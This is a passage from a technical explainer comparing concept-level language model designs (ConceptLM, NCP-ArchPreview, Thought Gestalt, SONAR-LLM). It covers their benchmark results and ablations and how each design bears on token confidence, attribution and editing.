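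1. The lower layers compute a hidden state for each token, as in any transformer.
2. The program averages the hidden states of every four tokens into one concept vector.
3. A separate set of layers (two in the main experiments) reads the concept vectors so far and predicts the next one as a mixture of codebook entries.
4. The program adds the predicted vector to the hidden states from which the model will predict the next four tokens.
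5. The upper layers read these sums and compute ordinary logits for the next token.

The model trains on the sum of three losses: token cross-entropy, the squared error of the predicted concept, and a loss that keeps the codebook close to the concepts that occur. *NCP-ArchPreview*'s concept mixture, described in the section on predictors, comes from this design.

The model mixes the entries instead of drawing one at random, so the earlier tokens fully determine the predicted concept. The probability of the next token is therefore the whole system's probability, with no second factor to multiply in. Like a token model, ConceptLM uses all of Anna's story when it assigns a probability to "noon", but it also has a predicted concept for the four-token group that contains "noon".

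Liu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with up to 1.5 billion parameters. On nine multiple-choice and word-prediction tests, the largest ConceptLM averaged 45.1%, against 43.9% for the standard model and 43.5% for one with two extra token layers and about as many parameters as ConceptLM. Perplexity on OpenWebText, the training data, fell from 14.99 to 14.40. The gain is modest, and little of it seems to come from predicting explicit concepts, because an earlier model called ContextLM, which has a similar upper level but no codebook or separate concept loss, scored 45.0%.

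A comparison of the losses supports this. Using a 160-million-parameter model with the same architecture throughout, Liu and colleagues switched the two extra losses on and off:

| Losses in training | Average accuracy | OpenWebText perplexity | Wikitext perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | 39.6% | 12.64 | 34.30 |
| Tokens and codebook | 39.8% | 12.62 | 33.66 |
| Tokens and concepts | 39.5% | 13.21 | 35.95 |
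| All three | 40.3% | 12.64 | 33.45 |

The concept loss helps only when combined with the codebook loss, and even then one of the two perplexities doesn't change. A token model with two extra ordinary layers reached 40.1%, so the advantage over it is 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

Liu and colleagues also added concept layers to Llama-3.1-8B and trained it further on 9.6 billion tokens. They emphasise that it scored 0.4 points higher on average than a version with extra token layers. It scored 0.1 points higher than the original Llama trained on the same text (47.6 against 47.5). The savings in time are clearer. The concept layers process a quarter as many positions, so training took 71 hours instead of the 80 for the version with extra token layers, and a question-answering test took 86 minutes instead of 99.

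### NCP-ArchPreview: the same idea at 8.9 billion parameters

*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (September 2026) presents a much larger version of ConceptLM, from an overlapping group of institutions. The Intern-NCP Team started from the design of OLMo-3-7B, an openly documented token model with 32 layers. They put eight concept layers between the first 16 and the last 16, added connections from earlier layers to later ones, and trained the model on 5.73 trillion tokens. Each concept covers four tokens, as in ConceptLM, and has 32 segments, each with a codebook of 128 entries.

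The model reached OLMo-3-7B's final training loss after 51.3% of the tokens and finished 0.091 lower, or about 9% lower in perplexity. It averaged 49.04 on a broad set of tests, against 46.59 for OLMo-3-7B, and scored 45.26% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, against 39.27%. After a second stage of training on more selective data, its average lead shrank to 0.59 points, and it fell slightly behind on code, with 38.77 against 39.42. The team suggests that code made up too small a share of the second stage's data.

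NCP-ArchPreview has 8.9 billion parameters, so part of this lead comes from size. To compare models of similar size, the team also trained a 40-layer token model with about as many parameters for the first 200 billion tokens. At the end of that run, NCP-ArchPreview's loss was close to the token model's but not lower. It used 85% of the computation because its concept layers run once per four tokens. The concept layers, the additional connections and the concept loss each lowered the training loss when added in turn. These results suggest that concepts reduce the computation needed to run the extra parameters, but not that they make a model better than a token model of the same size.

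NCP-ArchPreview still outputs a softmax over tokens, so the team could score correct answers by likelihood, which an LCM doesn't allow. On ten such tests, it averaged 0.811 bits per byte, 0.014 lower than OLMo-3-7B, though it did worse on some of them, including two reading-comprehension sets.

A further experiment suggests that the concepts contain information about words the model hasn't written yet. A small model proposed several tokens at a time, which NCP-ArchPreview then accepted or rejected. When the small model was also given the larger model's latest concept state, the average number of tokens accepted per round rose from 5.93 to 6.18. The number increased on all four tests, but the concept state might have helped by summarising the text so far rather than by providing information about the next words.

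#### Adjusting the codebooks

The codebooks also give developers a new way to change the model. The team trained only the codebooks and the layers that choose among their entries, 17 million parameters in all, on new material. For comparison, they trained the same number of parameters with LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. Average accuracy in maths rose from 30.56% to 34.83% with the codebooks and to 33.71% with LoRA. LoRA did far better on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where it raised accuracy from 40.28% to 57.76%, compared with 49.47% for the codebooks.

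The team attributes the second result to where factual knowledge is stored, which research on token models places largely in layers that codebook training leaves unchanged. Codebook training changes how the model handles a whole subject, so it doesn't help someone who wants to change Anna's departure time in one sentence. The codebook entries also have no known meanings, so a developer can't use them to work out which one to adjust.

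### Thought Gestalt: sentences as memory

Thought Gestalt, the model in Borazjanizadeh and McClelland's *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), keeps sentence vectors but doesn't predict them. It generates text one sentence at a time, token by token. At the end of each sentence, it computes a vector from the hidden state of the end-of-sentence token and adds it to a memory of the latest 40 sentence vectors. While generating the next sentence, the model can attend to that sentence's tokens and this memory, but not to the tokens of earlier sentences.

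Thought Gestalt's token layers generate text from records of past sentences, whereas an LCM's decoder generates it from a prediction of the next sentence. The text fully determines those records, so the product of the token probabilities is again the exact likelihood.

The model is trained only on token cross-entropy. When it predicts "noon" badly in the fifth sentence, the gradient passes through the memory and changes how the model encodes the timetable in the first sentence. When Borazjanizadeh and McClelland blocked that gradient in a run on 30 million tokens, perplexity rose from 29.8 to 35.0. An LCM never receives this signal because SONAR's encoder is frozen, although that encoder was trained separately.

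With 85 million parameters and 50 million tokens of Wikipedia text, Thought Gestalt reached a perplexity of 23.2, against 24.0 for GPT-2 trained on the same data. According to the fitted curves, GPT-2 would need 5–8% more data to match it. Part of the gain comes from information about where sentences end, since GPT-2 with added sentence-boundary markers reached 23.7. On 20 million tokens, GPT-2 with these markers did better than Thought Gestalt (36.6 against 37.1). But splitting the text into blocks of 25 tokens, the average sentence length, instead of sentences gave Thought Gestalt a perplexity of 24.7. If that result holds for larger models, it supports using real sentences as units, which neither ConceptLM nor NCP-ArchPreview does.

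Borazjanizadeh and McClelland also tested whether the model could reverse a relation. Given "The son of Michael is John.", it had to complete "The father of John is". Ordinary token models tend to repeat the wrong name. As the training data grew from 12 to 50 million tokens, the log probability of the right name minus that of the wrong name rose from about −2.5 to −1.1, so the right name went from about a twelfth as probable as the wrong one to about a third. The model improved faster than GPT-2 but was still usually wrong.

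When the question only repeated the original sentence, GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than Thought Gestalt did, because GPT-2 can copy the name from its input while Thought Gestalt has to recover it from a vector. This is a mild form of the LCM's problem with exact details. All these experiments are very small by current standards, as Borazjanizadeh and McClelland acknowledge, and the 0.8 difference in perplexity may not persist at larger scale.

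### Confidence, attribution and editing in the four designs

| | SONAR-LLM | ConceptLM | NCP-ArchPreview | Thought Gestalt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at the higher level | Vector of the next sentence | Vector for the next four tokens | Vector for the next four tokens | None; it stores finished sentences as vectors |
| Does the token path see earlier tokens? | Only in the current sentence | Yes, all | Yes, all | Only in the current sentence |
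| Main result | Far ahead of small LCMs, behind a token model on stories | 45.1% against 43.5% for a token model of similar size | OLMo-3-7B's final loss with 51.3% of the tokens, but more parameters | Perplexity of 23.2 against 24.0 for GPT-2 |
| Confidence | Exact token probabilities, limited by the frozen decoder | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Attribution | Partly: exact gradients, but through one vector per sentence | Preserved, with a second route through the concepts | Preserved, with a second route through the concepts | Direct within a sentence, through vectors for earlier ones |
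| Editing | Within a sentence; later sentences need re-encoding | Preserved, with a short delay in the concepts | Preserved in the token path; the concepts may need recomputing | Direct within a sentence, through vectors for later ones |

In the confidence row, "preserved" means that the model has ordinary token probabilities for its complete output. Those probabilities may not be well calibrated, and none of the four designs appears to have a published calibration test. In ConceptLM and NCP-ArchPreview, the concept loss acts on internal vectors, so there is no obvious reason for calibration to get worse. *Conceptizer* applies its concept loss directly to the next-token distribution, which could pull the probabilities away from the true frequencies.

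SONAR-LLM removes one obstacle to attribution. In a diffusion LCM, "timetable" may affect the output by switching some runs from the cancellation to the noon departure, and gradients can miss this. In SONAR-LLM, "timetable" would instead raise the probability of "noon" in every run, from, say, 0.5 to 0.7, and one gradient through the three networks measures how fast that probability changes. The averaging in SONAR's encoder and the words the decoder adds by itself remain obstacles.

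With ConceptLM, a researcher could also set the predicted concept to zero and recompute the probability of "noon". A large drop would suggest that the word depended on the concept prediction and not only on the tokens. But the upper layers rarely train without a concept, so some of the drop might come from the unfamiliar input. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

Editing differs more between the designs. Suppose the model would write that Anna's interview is on 12 March, but the date needs to be 14 March. In an LCM, forcing the decoder to write "14" leaves it with a vector that may encode only the 12th. With SONAR-LLM's vector, the decoder may give both dates some probability. If so, forcing "14" selects a continuation that was already available, and the rest of the sentence, including the day of the week, should fit the new date. In both designs, later sentences reflect the new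 date only if the program re-encodes the edited sentence.

In ConceptLM, the corrected "14" becomes an input token that the model can use when predicting every later token. The model predicted the concept for the current group of four tokens before the correction, so that concept may still favor the 12th for up to three more tokens. After that, the concepts also reflect the 14th. NCP-ArchPreview's concept layers may take longer to reflect the correction because, according to the technical report, they take their own earlier predictions as input during generation. A developer could avoid this delay by recomputing the concepts from the corrected tokens.

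Correcting the current sentence in Thought Gestalt works as it does in a token model. If the user changes an earlier sentence, the program has to recompute that sentence's vector and those of all later sentences, because each vector depends on the memory at that point. SONAR's vectors don't depend on earlier sentences.

Models that preserve the token path may lose the LCM's independence from language. ConceptLM, NCP-ArchPreview and Thought Gestalt learn their vectors from the tokens they train on, so nothing in training on English pushes them to give Swahili text the same vectors as equivalent English text. SONAR-LLM could in principle still read and write all of SONAR's languages. But its loss favours any vector from which the decoder writes good English, and that vector might decode badly into French. Meta's squared-error loss at least pulls predictions towards vectors that the decoder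 has learned to turn into any of its languages. Decoding SONAR-LLM's predictions into a second language would be an easy way to check, but Dragunov and colleagues leave multilingual tests for later.
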